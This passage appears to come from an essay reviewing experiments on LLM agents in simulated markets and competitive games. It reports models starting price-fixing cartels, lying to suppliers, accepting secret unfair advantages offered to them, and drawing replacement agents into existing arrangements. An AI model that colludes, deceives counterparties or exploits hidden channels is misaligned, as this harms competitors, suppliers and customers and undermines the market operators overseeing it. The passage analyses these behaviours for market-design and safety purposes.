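Unlike a cartel, these agents faced a rule that nobody could satisfy, so treating a summary as good enough may have seemed reasonable. Cahyono also tried two market settings, but they gave no usable test because fresh agents didn't price competitively to begin with. The results are still discouraging for a market operator who relies on expelling offenders, because the operator can't wipe participants' memories and those who remain may draw a replacement into the old arrangement. The operator's nearest equivalent to repairing the channel is to make collusion less profitable, as a minimum price does with a bidding ring.

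### Ability, training and selection

A model has to see an opportunity before it can take it, and Opus 5.5 evidently saw its chances to collude. But models of similar skill differ too much in whether they take such opportunities for ability to be the whole explanation, and training also plays a part. GPT-6 Astra's record also shows that a model can lead the field in this simulation without lying to suppliers.

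Training may work less well against channels that nobody has named. A developer can teach a model to refuse price-fixing because it is a well-known offence with an established name. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), Zeng and Rudzicz offered models in competitive games a secret advantage to share with one other player. The offer described the advantage as unfair, and models faced no penalty for refusing. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time.

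Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the two models that always refused. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same advantages neutrally, Claude accepted a private line to another player every time and secret strategic hints about half the time, while Qwen accepted the private line 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted under the neutral description and refused under the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also refused tools that were fair and open to everyone, so its refusals may have had little to do with fairness. A model that accepts a neutral offer may not realise that it harms anyone. But a newly discovered loophole won't be labelled unfair, so a superhuman strategist would need good judgement about channels its developers had never considered.

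Even if some developers solve this, a market operator usually doesn't choose which models its participants use. Suppose 30 firms join a market, and each independently has a 10% chance of using a model that is willing to exploit it. There is then a 96% chance that at least one firm does, which is enough to exploit a software flaw, and an 82% chance that at least two do, which is enough for a side deal. Firms also write their agents' instructions and can retrain openly published models.

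Competition could make this worse. If exploitation is profitable, firms that use exploitative models will grow, and others will copy them. The experiments only partly support this. Fable 5 started every cartel in its Arena games and came last, and in Lee's mixed markets Gemini kept prices high while DeepSeek and Claude earned more. Selection might therefore favour models that profit from a cartel without organising it. A reputation for honesty could also help a firm keep its suppliers, but only if they find out when its agent lies. In Project Deal, most people with a weaker agent didn't notice that it had got them worse prices, so customers may also be slow to notice what an agent does.

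The experiments also don't show whether a good bidding rule pushes participants towards other channels. To test that, a researcher would give the same models the same private chat in a second-price and a first-price auction, and count how often they used it to make a deal. More side deals in the second-price auction would not be enough to show this, because bidding rings are also more stable there. The researcher would also have to check whether the models began looking for a deal after working out that a cleverer bid couldn't help them.
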